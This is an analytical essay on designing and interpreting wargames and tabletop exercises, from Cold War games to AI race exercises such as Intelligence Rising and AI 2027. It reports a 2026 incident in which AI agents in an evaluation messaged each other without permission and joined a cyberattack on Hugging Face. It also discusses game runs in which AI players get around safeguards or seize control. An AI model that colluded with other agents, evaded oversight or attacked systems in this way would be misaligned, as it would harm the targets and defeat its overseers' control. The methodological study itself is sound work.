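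These were real forecasts, and they were right on the main point. Armstrong also counts a Pentagon game on the bombing of North Vietnam, apparently one of this series, as a success for role-play. However, the outcomes depended heavily on the control team's estimates of how much bombing North Vietnam could endure and how the American public would react, and not only on the players' decisions. The series is therefore at least as much evidence of the control team's expert judgement as of the value of gaming.

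Some players objected at the time. LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they put human emotion above calculations of damage. Schneider accepts that being right doesn't prove the games deserved to be believed, and her husband suggested that they may just have been lucky.

We also can't count the hits and misses of the whole series. The records of the 1963 game are missing, and no one attached probabilities to the conclusions. Overlapping groups of officials played the ten games, so the ten results amount to fewer than ten independent forecasts.

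McCone and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, both wrote that the games had made them less confident in bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown them ineffective. But Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached President Johnson.

Schneider thinks a game has the most influence when officials have not yet made up their minds. McNamara already had a strategy by the time he saw the Sigma results. By contrast, Schelling's Berlin games took place before the crisis, and Kennedy administration officials remembered them when it came.

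Other warnings went unheeded, as Sigma's did. In the 1990s General Anthony Zinni ran Desert Crossing, a game on the aftermath of an invasion of Iraq, and concluded that rebuilding the country would be slow and very difficult. The planners of the later invasion overlooked it. In New Zealand, executives of an electricity company played the managers of its competitors to predict how a new market would work. They found the result so implausible that they ignored it. One of them later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", as the company had found out to its detriment.

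Many remembered successes are stories of ignored advice, because when a game warns that a policy will fail and officials drop the policy, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. Ignored warnings are also more likely to be remembered if they proved correct. The remembered cases are therefore a poor guide to how often games are right.

### The monkeypox exercise

In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference held a tabletop exercise about a monkeypox pandemic. The scenario began in May 2022, when terrorists released an engineered strain of the virus in the fictional country of Brinia. In May 2022, health authorities reported a real outbreak of monkeypox in Britain and then in many other countries. Some people online concluded that the organisers must have known about it in advance.

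The scenario matched the real outbreak in virus and month, but in little else. The real outbreak came from a natural strain that nobody released on purpose. In the scenario, 270 million people died within 18 months, while the real outbreak killed fewer than 200 in its first year.

The coincidence is less strange than it looks, because designers choose threats that specialists already worry about, and monkeypox outbreaks had been growing more common in Africa for years. Designers also tend to set scenarios only a year or two ahead, so that players can imagine the world they are in. Many organisations run such exercises, so some scenarios will resemble real events.

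The virus and the date came from the designers, as did the Kyoto Protocol in Parson's briefing books, so even a much closer match would not have shown that the exercise was valuable. People could misread AI exercises in the same way, and an organiser can reduce that risk by publishing, before the event, the reasons for choosing a scenario.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 as a forecast. It describes, month by month, how a race to build AGI might unfold. According to the project's *About Us* page, the scenario drew on experience from more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people. It also drew on separate estimates of how fast AI would improve and how much money it would earn, with independent forecasts from the company FutureSearch.

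Trend estimates suggest when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. The exercises help the authors imagine what companies and governments would do at that point, which they can't learn from trend lines.

The group has run the exercise more than 30 times. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last point in the scenario that the authors consider anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures.

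The starting date matters for judging the games. When the authors graded the scenario and updated their forecasts in 2026, only predictions for dates before April 2027 could have come due. Those predictions are mostly about the pace of AI progress. For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. A figure like this can show whether the scenario's trends are too fast or too slow, but not whether players were right about how a president would respond to a stolen AI, because that part of the story has not had a chance to happen.

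The results of the exercises would be hard to score in any case. The group reports that cyberattacks always occur, that China sometimes invades Taiwan, and that a few runs end in a world war. "Sometimes" and "a few" are not probabilities, and the group does not claim they are. The results also depend on the starting position, so if no company builds such a coder by April 2027, or if China never steals it, we will not learn whether the games were right.

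### A worked example: Robot Insurgency and Hugging Face

The following comparison with RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario shows how scoring can go wrong, because RAND never offered the scenario as a forecast.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had been exchanging messages without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

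| Feature | RAND's scenario | July 2026 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | AI agents outside human control | OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation | Partly |
| Attribution | Unknown at first, traced to AI a week later | Traced to AI nine days after the attack began | Yes |
| Target | Vehicles, drones, robots, water and power | A company that hosts AI models | No |
| Deaths | 26 in Los Angeles | None reported | No |
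| Spread | Networks worldwide, then factories | No worldwide spread | No |

The forecast came true if it is read as "AI agents will carry out a cyberattack that people only later trace to them", but not if it is read as "AI agents will attack physical infrastructure and kill people". Someone who chooses between these readings in August 2026 can therefore count the forecast as right or wrong.

The date can be adjusted in the same way. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead, so July 2026 fits if the count starts between January and July 2025. A scorer could count from the first run, the last run or the report's publication, choosing whichever makes the date fit.

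RAND also had at least nine scenarios to compare with events. With nine independent scenarios, each with a 10% chance of loosely resembling something that happened in the following 18 months, the chance of at least one resemblance would be 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%. Anyone who reports the resemblance to Robot Insurgency should also report how closely the other scenarios matched events.

Even a perfect match would have tested only RAND's script. To test the players' responses, someone would need to have recorded a prediction of what officials would do in such a crisis and then compared it with what they did.

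### Making a forecast that someone can score

An organiser who wants to predict should settle the following points before the first session.

1. **Write the question so that a stranger could judge it.** It needs an event, a deadline and a named source or person to decide unclear cases. For example, "Will the company and the regulator sign an inspection agreement by 30 June, according to the regulator's website?"
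2. **List every outcome, including "something else".** The list should come from people who don't know how the dispute will end, and the organiser shouldn't change it after play begins.
3. **State the conditions.** If the forecast applies only once a crisis has begun, it is void if the crisis never comes. The organiser should also say what happens to the score if the sponsor changes policy because of the forecast.
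4. **Fix the number of sessions and the way to turn them into probabilities.** If *k* of *n* sessions end in a given outcome and there are *m* possible outcomes, a simple estimate is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + *m*). This keeps an outcome that no session produced from getting a probability of zero.
5. **Collect rival forecasts.** A few people should answer the same question without playing, because a role-play that does no better than they do was not worth the trouble.
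6. **Publish the forecast with a date, along with every other forecast from the same series.** If the subject is secret, the organiser can deposit it with someone outside the team.
7. **Choose the scoring formula.** The Brier score is a common one. It adds up the squared differences between each outcome's probability and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better.

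Suppose a role-play has three possible outcomes, and of ten sessions, seven end in a signed agreement, three in a refusal and none in the third outcome. The formula in step 4 gives probabilities of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13, or about 62%, 31% and 8%. If the parties sign, the Brier score is 0.25. If the company refuses, it is 0.86. Giving each outcome an equal chance would score 0.67 in either case.

One good score could easily be luck, so the organiser has to repeat the procedure on other questions. If role-play forecasts are right 62% of the time and guesses are right 28% of the time, about 20 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An institute could collect that many from ordinary disputes over AI, such as negotiations, lawsuits and votes, without waiting for a catastrophe.

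## Choosing players and allowing for their biases

It is a bad assumption that the choice of players hardly matters in an exercise about AI, though this may be true for some other purposes. Most of Green's role-players were students, and they still predicted real decisions about twice as well as game theorists did.

### Matching players to the purpose

To find ways a plan could fail, the organiser needs players who would run into different obstacles. For a plan to isolate data centres, the players could be an engineer who would have to do it, a lawyer who would have to approve it, a diplomat who would have to explain it to an ally, and a critic of the plan. The group doesn't have to resemble a cabinet, because anything the players notice can be checked outside the game.

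The best players for a forecast are people who hold the real decision-makers' posts, held them recently, or work closely with those who do. The Hoover Institution recommends players whose expertise and demographics mirror those of real decision-makers. Green's students did well without that match, perhaps because a page of text was enough to explain what each side wanted. A briefing can't explain how a particular president would weigh an AI company's assurances, so players have to judge that from their own experience.

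In an experiment, having similar groups matters more than having senior players. If a few of the 78 groups testing a hotline include a former minister, the organiser should split those groups evenly between the two versions. Otherwise the ministers' habits could look like an effect of the hotline.

Senior players also have little time. Averch and Lavin limited the first of their three games to two afternoons so that busy people could come. The five-person teams then had too little time to reconcile their views, and the captains were reluctant to impose a plan. An organiser who has a minister for only two hours may learn little beyond the minister's first reaction.

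### RAND's two Cold War games

In the mid-1950s, two RAND divisions built rival games, both called the Cold War Game, and their players behaved very differently. The mathematicians' game led to nuclear war several times. In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, in charge of an artificial Middle Eastern power, then occupied them both. The last round ended in atomic war after about two years of game time. The social scientists ran their game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

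It would be easy to conclude that mathematicians are more warlike than social scientists, but the games also had very different designs.

| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Players managed 19 countries between them | Teams played the leaders of particular governments |
| Secrecy | Players could see each other's boards | Moves went through referees, who could leak them |
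| Effects of moves | Fixed rules; one hydrogen-bomb attack could destroy half a country's capital and 30% of its population | Referees' judgement, with a "nature" team adding famines, deaths and unrest |
| Length | Two weeks | A few days at first, later about a month |

John Emery, who tells this history in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, attributes the social scientists' restraint mainly to realism, which made players feel how serious their decisions were. W. P. Davison of RAND observed that people who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious in the game as the leaders they had criticised. This supports Emery's explanation, because the same people behaved differently in a new setting. But it is one man's impression, and Davison later directed a similar game.

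The players differed too. Three senior State Department officials and several specialists on the countries involved played in the social scientists' fourth round. The mathematicians' players included only one political scientist, who complained that the game allowed no real political action. RAND did not have each group play the other's game, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the players and how much from the rules.

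### Experts, students and the public

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records to study how senior American officials played Cold War games. The sample included 26 games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1958 and 1972, which followed the RAND social scientists' model. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of these games. According to Emery's summary, elite players were more reluctant than others to use them. They feared retaliation, worried about their reputations, and often thought conventional weapons would work better. Players who have never had to defend a decision to allies or the press may think less about reputation.

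Reddie and Goldblum found much less difference among the 1,275 players of SIGNAL, their online game. Having more players with a degree, knowledge of nuclear issues or experience in national security made a negligible difference to whether anyone in a game used nuclear weapons. But each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that someone would use a large nuclear weapon by about 40%. However, the main analysis involved 30 tests, relating six characteristics of players to five measures of nuclear use. One or two would probably pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, and three did. The players also came largely from a university laboratory and an online marketplace, so the result is weak evidence of how cabinet ministers would play.

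In a third comparison, *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* (Mandel, 1977) describes student games at Yale that copied a CIA game about islands disputed by China and Vietnam. Students with and without relevant expertise produced similar results, and these resembled results from professional games at MIT and RAND. Mandel concluded that valid findings may not always require professional players.

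Researchers have disagreed about whether games with inexperienced players can support conclusions about policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, Harold Guetzkow, Charles Hermann and others ran the same game repeatedly with inexperienced players and drew general conclusions about behaviour in crises. Lincoln Bloomfield, who directed the MIT games, objected in the journal *Orbis* in 1984 that such players learn a lot from a game but contribute little to policy. He argued that nobody has a satisfactory model of how a government makes security decisions, so a game has to rely on the models in experienced professionals' heads.

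The two sides mostly drew different kinds of conclusion. Games played by students can support a claim such as "teams consider fewer options when they are short of time", if enough teams show it. Mandel needed this kind of claim because he studied how crises distort decisions and perceptions. But students don't know the Commerce Department, so their games can't establish that it "would block this order". Bloomfield is right when the answer depends on knowledge that only insiders have.

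### Stakes, scores and rank

Nobody has measured most players' biases well enough to correct for them with a formula. Reddie (2024) lists sample bias among wargaming's problems and says that researchers are only beginning to understand such laboratory effects. An organiser can still reduce these biases and look for signs of them in the record.

The most obvious bias is the risk-taking that Rubel described, which comes partly from having nothing real at stake. Averch and Lavin add that players' decisions meet little of the resistance that even a president's orders can meet. This bias appears in the notes as drastic action after a short discussion, with no mention of casualties or of the following week. Realism and a slower pace seem to help, and the organiser can also continue past the climax so that players have to deal with what they caused. In one survey of 77 participants in MIT games,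 65% described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". But players who feel strongly don't necessarily behave like real leaders, and could even be more cautious than them.

Some people play to win or to entertain the room. Staff at RAND's laboratory objected to using chips and a board in the mathematicians' game because they thought it would become "just a game". Warning signs include a cluster of bold moves near the end and players who talk about points instead of their country's interests. A good remedy is in the RAND social scientists' rules, which allowed players to submit their reasons and expectations along with a move and allowed the referee to demand them. A move deserves little weight if the player can't explain it in terms of the role.

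Deference is harder to see, because a junior player who disagrees with a general may say nothing. Quick unanimity after the most senior person speaks is a warning sign. In their second game, Averch and Lavin had a member of the control team sit with each group and write down minority views that did not prevail. Players can also report in a questionnaire whether their own opinion differed from the group's, as in the Hoover Institution's *Group 1 Questions (NC3 Access/Vulnerabilities)*. The senior person can also agree to speak last. In a forecast, though, some deference is realistic, because real cabinets defer to presidents. Choosing a suitable person to play the president then matters more than making everyone equal.

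### Playing someone else's part

People often play a rival as a stereotype because they know their own government's arguments in detail but only the other side's reputation. Averch and Lavin noticed that their Soviet teams answered American moves in kind more often than the Soviet Union had done in real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, an answer in kind might have included pressure on Berlin. The American teams argued at length about how to escalate, while the Soviet teams rarely disagreed about doctrine. A lack of disputes within a rival team may be a sign of stereotyping, although in these games the Soviet teams' simpler task may also help explain it.

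Averch and Lavin suggested staffing the Soviet team with specialists on the Soviet Union and imitating Soviet bureaucracy within it. The RAND social scientists used such specialists, and their Soviet team modernised its forces while following an outwardly peaceful policy, which divided the NATO allies. A team playing a stereotype might not have thought of this. In an AI exercise, a Chinese team could include people who study Chinese politics and have separate roles for the party leadership, the army and an AI company.

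Players may also act as they think a role demands. Someone playing a defence minister may argue for force because defence ministers do so in films. Mandel mentions an MIT game in which the players' roles matched the agencies they came from. If the people in military roles had taken a harder line in such a game, nobody could have told whether the role or their military career was the reason. Having some players switch roles between runs can help to separate the two effects. Bloomfield recommended putting military officers in civilian roles and civilians in military ones, and officials who had played at MIT rated exchanging roles as the most useful part.

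The organiser also has to tell players whether to do what they think best or what they think the person they are playing would do. In the social scientists' game, the teams playing other governments had to predict what those governments would do, but the American team could follow whatever strategy it thought best. Its moves were therefore a poor guide to what the American government would do. Without a clear instruction, some players in a team may choose what they think best while others try to predict, and the team's moves can't then be read as either a recommendation or a forecast.

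### Protecting an employer and pleasing the organiser

Officials and company employees may protect their institutions. Suppose a cloud company has told regulators that it can isolate a data centre within an hour, but it would really take a day. Its head of security is unlikely to admit this in front of the regulators. One sign of this bias in the notes is a player who recites the official procedure and never reports a shortage, a delay or a mistake. It can help to promise not to attribute remarks, or to ask the player to take another organisation's role. The organiser should still check the player's claims with the people who would do the work.

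Players also guess what the organisers want. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal to participants what a researcher hopes to find, and Mandel lists them among the flaws in studies of political games. In Averch and Lavin's third game, the Soviet team was ready to accept American terms after learning that a key country was wavering. The control team then changed that country's behaviour so that the crisis could continue. Players who notice an intervention like this may infer that the organisers want a crisis, and may then stop trying to end it.

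It is therefore suspicious if players suddenly lose interest in compromise after such an intervention. Letting the crisis end early and using the remaining time for another scenario is better. Facilitators who don't know the hypothesis give fewer hints, and organisers can use a short questionnaire afterwards to ask players what they thought the organisers hoped to see.

### Who accepts the invitation

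People who spend a day on an exercise about AI catastrophe may be more worried about AI than the officials they play. An exercise on adopting AI for defence may attract people who sell AI, who are probably less worried. Either group can quickly agree on conclusions that a more mixed group would have disputed.

Even attitudes with no obvious connection to a crisis can affect players' decisions. People who support the death penalty tend to be more willing to support using nuclear weapons against an adversary, according to research cited in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). This is a correlation between attitudes, not a wargame result, but players' opinions about AI seem even more likely to affect their decisions in an AI exercise.

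Suppose that worried players in the president's role order a shutdown in 80% of runs and unworried players do so in 30%. If 90% of the players are worried, they will order a shutdown in 75% of runs overall. If only 20% of real officials share that worry, they would order one in 40% of cases. More runs with players recruited in the same way would only make the organiser more confident in the 75% figure.

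Organisers can address selection bias by inviting people for the jobs they hold, rather than from a mailing list of people interested in AI risk, and by recording who declines. Asking each player to estimate AI risk before the briefing lets the organiser compare the decisions of worried and unworried players afterwards. If their decisions differ, the report should give both results. For exploration, it may be enough to reserve several places for people who think the scenario is silly.

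### A person playing an advanced AI

Players can prepare to represent a foreign government by studying its past decisions and talking to people who have negotiated with it. They have no such record to study for an AI more capable than any human, and perhaps nobody knows what that system would want.

Wargames produce data about people, as designers of games with AI players wrote in War on the Rocks. Players bring beliefs and attitudes to risk from their careers, which help when they play officials but get in the way when they play an AI. A player might make the AI seek revenge or admiration, as people do, or follow the plot of a film. Even if the organisers assign the AI a goal, the player has to guess how such a system would pursue it.

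Human players also can't think of a move that only a more capable mind would find. An umpire can announce that the AI has found one, but the umpire then has to assume that it would work. And one person can't act as hundreds of agents at once, like those that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Organisers can make up for some of the AI's advantage in speed and information by giving the role to a team of specialists, letting them read the government's messages and giving them a week to prepare moves that the government must answer in ten minutes.

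A safeguard's failure in a game is much better evidence than its success. If players with ordinary abilities get around a safeguard, a more capable system with the same access could probably do so too, but if they can't, such a system still might. The argument is weaker when the method depends on something people may still do better, such as exploiting a long friendship with an official. The argument also gives no reason to think that a real system would try.

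| Conclusion from the exercise | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| "Officials didn't know who could order a shutdown" | Yes; it concerns people, and a lawyer can check it |
| "Officials blamed China for the AI's attack" | Yes, as a possible mistake, if the evidence they received was realistic |
| "The AI team got around this safeguard" | Yes, if engineers can confirm the method and the umpire did not simply grant it |
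| "The AI team could not get around this safeguard" | Only for opponents with human abilities |
| "The AI would accept a deal with the government" | No; a person accepted it |
| "The AI took control in six of ten runs" | Not as a forecast; the figure depends on the player's theory and the powers the umpire granted |

It also helps to repeat the exercise with AI players who disagree about what advanced systems would be like. One might expect them to seek power patiently, and another might expect them to be confused and work against each other. If officials fail to agree on a response in both versions, they have a problem whichever theory is right. If a plan works only against confused systems, the people proposing it should say that it assumes AI will be like that.

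### What to record about the players

RAND's breakdown of the Robot Insurgency players by seniority is a good start. A report can protect people's names and still include these facts:

- how the organisers recruited players, how many people they invited, and how many declined or left early
- each player's field, seniority, type of employer and relevant experience, including any part in earlier runs
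- any player who works for another player, for the sponsor or for an organisation with an interest in the result
- who played which role, and whether the instruction was to do what seemed best or to predict the real person's behaviour
- players' estimates of the risk before and after play
- private disagreement with the group's decisions, and what players thought the organisers wanted to find
- for an AI role, who played it, what goal and abilities the organisers gave it, how long the player had to prepare, and how the player expected such a system to behave

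## Setting the rules and deciding what moves lead to

Even well-chosen players can respond only to the world the organisers give them. Suppose a designer believes that nobody can verify a pause in AI development, and so gives every secret AI project a 90% chance of going undetected. Players agree to a pause, notice the odds and cheat. The organisers then conclude in their after-action report that pauses don't hold. Although the players made real decisions, this is an artificial outcome, a result that comes more from the organisers' assumptions than from anything the players knew or chose.

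### Where artificial outcomes come from

The rules are the easiest place to see how a game's design shapes its results. A role-play by Contrary Research, based on AI 2027, has no dice, so a good plan can't fail through bad luck. Its outcomes are supposed to depend on the quality of each team's strategy. Dice decide a great deal in Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports that running the game taught the facilitators to respect the role of arbitrary factors. Luck mattered in the game because the designers had included dice, though arbitrary factors may matter in the real world too.

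The options a game offers are harder to notice. If the only teams are the United States, China and two technology companies, any serious conflict will involve some of them. A government team that can take two actions per turn will neglect most of its problems, no matter how capable its players are.

Umpires' rulings act as rules that nobody wrote down beforehand. An umpire who thinks Congress would block the nationalisation of an AI company will make it fail in the game, and the players will conclude that nationalisation is hard.

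The organiser can judge whether an outcome is artificial by asking whether the players could have produced the opposite result. If they couldn't, the outcome is an assumption built into the game. If they could, but the rules rewarded what they did, the outcome is evidence about how people respond to those incentives, and somebody still has to show that the real incentives are similar. The most informative outcomes are those that players chose without a reward or against their interests in the game.

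### Rigid, free and mixed adjudication

Which kind of adjudication works best depends on what the organiser wants to learn.

| Purpose | Suitable adjudication | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Free or mixed, so that players can try things the designer did not foresee | The umpire's beliefs pass for facts |
| Measuring the effect of one change | Rigid, so that every group faces the same consequences | A wrong rule distorts every run in the same way |
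| Forecasting a decision | As little as possible, because the players' own decision is the forecast | If an umpire decides the ending, the forecast is the umpire's |

Rigid rules produce consistent results, and people easily mistake that consistency for evidence. For example, a rule that makes cyberattacks succeed too often will bias every run in the same direction. The advantage of rigid rules is that critics can read them and object to them.

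Free adjudication can handle a move nobody expected, but it depends on what one person can work out in a few minutes. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes The Endgame, a live game in which about 40 players take roles such as AI companies, investors and the Chinese government. One person who had played both this game and the AI Futures Project's exercise wanted more accurate responses to players' creative strategies, and felt that the game master's need to rule quickly had limited both games. Quick rulings are a serious drawback in a game meant to reveal unfamiliar consequences, because a hurried game master will probably choose the most familiar one.

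Free adjudication is more useful when the umpire states the assumption behind each ruling, for example "the engineers isolate the data centre, assuming that the attackers haven't locked them out". A notetaker can record these assumptions for experts to check after the game. It also helps if someone other than the facilitator adjudicates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention white cells, people who take part only as adjudicators, as a way to keep players from doubting the facilitator's objectivity.

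Role-play forecasting needs hardly any adjudication, which may be part of its appeal. The people playing nurses and managers in Green's study either reached a settlement or didn't, so no umpire had to work out what a strike would do to the hospital. The outcomes of the Sigma games, by contrast, depended heavily on the control team's estimates.

If an umpire overrules the dice or the tables, the organisers should record the original result, the umpire's decision and the reason for it, because two of the best-known scandals in wargaming began with an overruling.

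### Midway and Millennium Challenge

The Japanese games before Midway, in which somebody raised the possibility of an American ambush, are also notorious for their umpiring. When American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, Masatake Okumiya, the officer adjudicating the attack, rolled the dice and got nine hits, which sank two carriers. Admiral Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the hits to three, so that only one carrier sank. That carrier then reappeared in the next part of the games, which covered later operations in the South Pacific. The account comes from a book Okumiya wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida, an airman aboard one of the Japanese carriers at Midway. Historians have found parts of Fuchida's version of the battle unreliable, but Okumiya knew about the dice roll firsthand.

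Ugaki's ruling on the attack by bombers from the island was closer to the truth than the dice were, though people usually tell this as a story about an admiral who refused to accept a warning. In the real battle, those bombers failed to hit a single Japanese carrier, and aircraft from the American carriers sank all four. Even so, Ugaki had no good reason to bring back the sunk carrier without asking what its loss would mean for the plan.

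The US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge in the summer of 2002. It cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception and struck first with missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships.

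The controllers put the fleet back and continued because thousands of troops were waiting to practise landings and parachute drops. But they also restricted what the red force could do next, as Micah Zenko recounts in *Red Team* (2015), and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The official report later conceded that these restrictions had eventually scripted the result.

Restoring a sunken fleet can be sensible if the aim is to give people practice or to examine a later stage of a war. The organisers should then report both the defeat and the result after the restart. In Millennium Challenge, the blue force's eventual victory was not evidence that its new methods worked, because the controllers had ensured that it would win.

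### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising has one of the fullest published accounts of any AI game. It grew out of an unstructured role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. It now has five versions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most had eight to 12 participants.

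Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually an American one such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents about two years and works as follows.

1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team commits to two policy actions, which it can word however it likes, and divides its AI research effort among projects. It can keep either part secret.
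3. The facilitator resolves all the teams' choices at the same time, using judgement, the teams' resources and dice.
4. The facilitator narrates what has changed, including new problems caused by AI products.

The resources are a budget and three kinds of power, which the rules call soft, hard and cyber.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries make others possible. It has two branches, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, either as a single AGI that pursues goals or as a broad collection of AI services. Each team that deploys such a system then rolls to find out whether it is safe. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly. The facilitator usually asks for a roll even when all parties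 keep an agreement to wait for safe AI.

The teams have their own victory conditions, and under some conditions everyone loses. A global stability score starts at seven out of ten and typically falls to two or three by the fourth turn.

### Which patterns came from the players

The facilitators grouped their observations into 12 recurring patterns and listed the relevant rules beside most of them, so readers can check where those patterns may have come from. The last column below is a judgement based on those rules.

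| Reported pattern | Rule or ruling behind it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Teams spy, hack and deceive each other | Teams have cyber power and can act in secret | Both; the rules gave the means, and players chose to lie |
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI together | Public breakthroughs, some of them introduced by the facilitator, help every team | Mostly rules |
| Companies race and leave safety until late | Research progress helps a team win | Mostly rules |
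| The team that is behind attacks the leader | Victory conditions, and a final turn | Both |
| Blocs form along national lines | The teams are American and Chinese, but no rule makes them merge | Mostly players |
| Taiwan matters but doesn't decide the game | The facilitator decides what a blockade does | Players raise it; the facilitator sets its effect |
| Cooperation is hard, and nationalisation is easier in China | American nationalisation faces extra checks; the facilitator may ask parties in secret whether they will break a treaty | Rules for nationalisation, players for broken treaties |
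| Governments react late and stability falls | New AI products create problems faster than two actions per turn can solve them | Mostly rules |
| American elections disrupt long-term strategy | Dice help decide an election every two turns | Rules for the elections, players for what the new president does |
| Washington and American companies argue over autonomous weapons | The technology tree includes the weapons | Both |
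| Teams compete for researchers, data and chips | These determine how fast research goes | Rules |
| Supply disruptions slow AI but don't stop it | The facilitator decides how large the slowdown is | Facilitator |

The late reaction of governments is the clearest artificial outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early on regulation or foresight. Government teams rarely did so, and they struggled to think of inventive policies. That behaviour came from the players and is still useful to know about. But with only two actions a turn, a team facing disinformation, an election and a rival's army may reasonably put off a problem that hasn't arrived yet.

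Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates" growing alarm that runaway competition will drive reckless adoption of unsafe technologies. A game that rewards competitors for racing can show how a race might go wrong, but validating that alarm requires evidence from real companies.

When several teams in a game deploy advanced AI, the ending depends on how the rules combine the systems' chances of being safe, as well as on the players' choices. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure). With one system, the chance of a good ending is 70%. If there are three systems with separate rolls and all must be safe, it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, even if every team is equally careful. Separate rolls assume that the systems fail independently, but if all three teams used the same safety technique, their systems might succeed or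 fail together, and the chance would stay near 70%. A safe system might also help contain an unsafe one.

Nationalisation is harder for the American team than for the Chinese team almost directly because of the facilitator's rulings. When the American team tries to take over a company, the facilitator may require a dice roll for opposition in Congress, or another for the company's legal challenge. These checks are plausible, but a finding that nationalisation is harder in the United States then only reflects the facilitator's knowledge of American politics.

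National blocs are more likely to have come from the players. The Chinese government and company teams often sat at the same table and planned their turns together, though the facilitators had presented them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. However, most sessions took place in Britain or the United States, and none of the listed locations was in China, so the players may have shown how Westerners interested in AI imagine Chinese companies behave. The same doubt applies to the report that China acts more consistently than the United States to reduce catastrophic risk, especially since the American team had to face regular elections.

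The most striking observation is that no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so, so they probably had such concerns, but something pushed them to deploy anyway.

Teams may have chosen not to wait because the game was about to end. They often reached this stage on the final turn, when waiting would probably have meant giving up victory. In SIGNAL, the measured rate of nuclear weapon use was likewise higher when the last round was included. A real company could wait three months and still exist, though it might lose its lead. The choice may therefore reflect the pressure of either a race or a deadline, and the 43 games can't separate the two.

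### How much the reports of 43 games can support

The data are mainly three facilitators' recollections. They filled in a standard form after only 17 of the 43 games and wrote a client report for about a quarter of them. To prepare the paper, each facilitator read the forms from their own games and listed answers to three questions. A colleague who hadn't facilitated then led them in sorting the answers into groups. This is a sensible way to collect experience, but it favours memorable games and produces phrases like "often" and "in quite a few games" instead of counts.

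The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could push the stories in particular directions. Because they regularly compared notes, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Their rulings on nationalisation and the safety of advanced systems differed, and these rulings greatly affect how a game ends.

The games made the facilitators much more worried about a military conflict over AI, and more accepting of China winning the race if Western states kept their autonomy. They had watched dozens of teams turn to weapons near the end, which probably affected their opinions. But their view of China rests partly on how mostly European and American players portrayed it, and the authors themselves doubt that confident role-play is necessarily accurate.

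The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to show players that it could be fast and partly to keep world politics familiar during play. They later found this pace more accurate than their own estimates, based on evidence from real AI systems that running more games could not have provided.

The project may also have missed a chance to test one of its reported patterns, that government teams lacked inventive policies. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflected new research on how to govern advanced AI, but they excluded games with this addition from the paper, which kept the set consistent. If government teams with the policy tree acted earlier and more effectively, part of the problem was that the first version gave them too little to work with. The pattern would be much more convincing if they still reacted late.

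### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise has fewer fixed rules. It takes about four hours and works for eight to 14 people. A later version, announced in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, moves the start to January 2028, when a leading American company has built an AI that works like a remote employee. The roles include the US government, China, the company's leadership, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of the scenario.

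The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides contested actions. The game uses dice only when the result is genuinely uncertain, and the facilitator judges when that is the case. If the facilitator is sure that a cyberattack would succeed, there is no roll, and the players may never learn that anyone could have doubted it.

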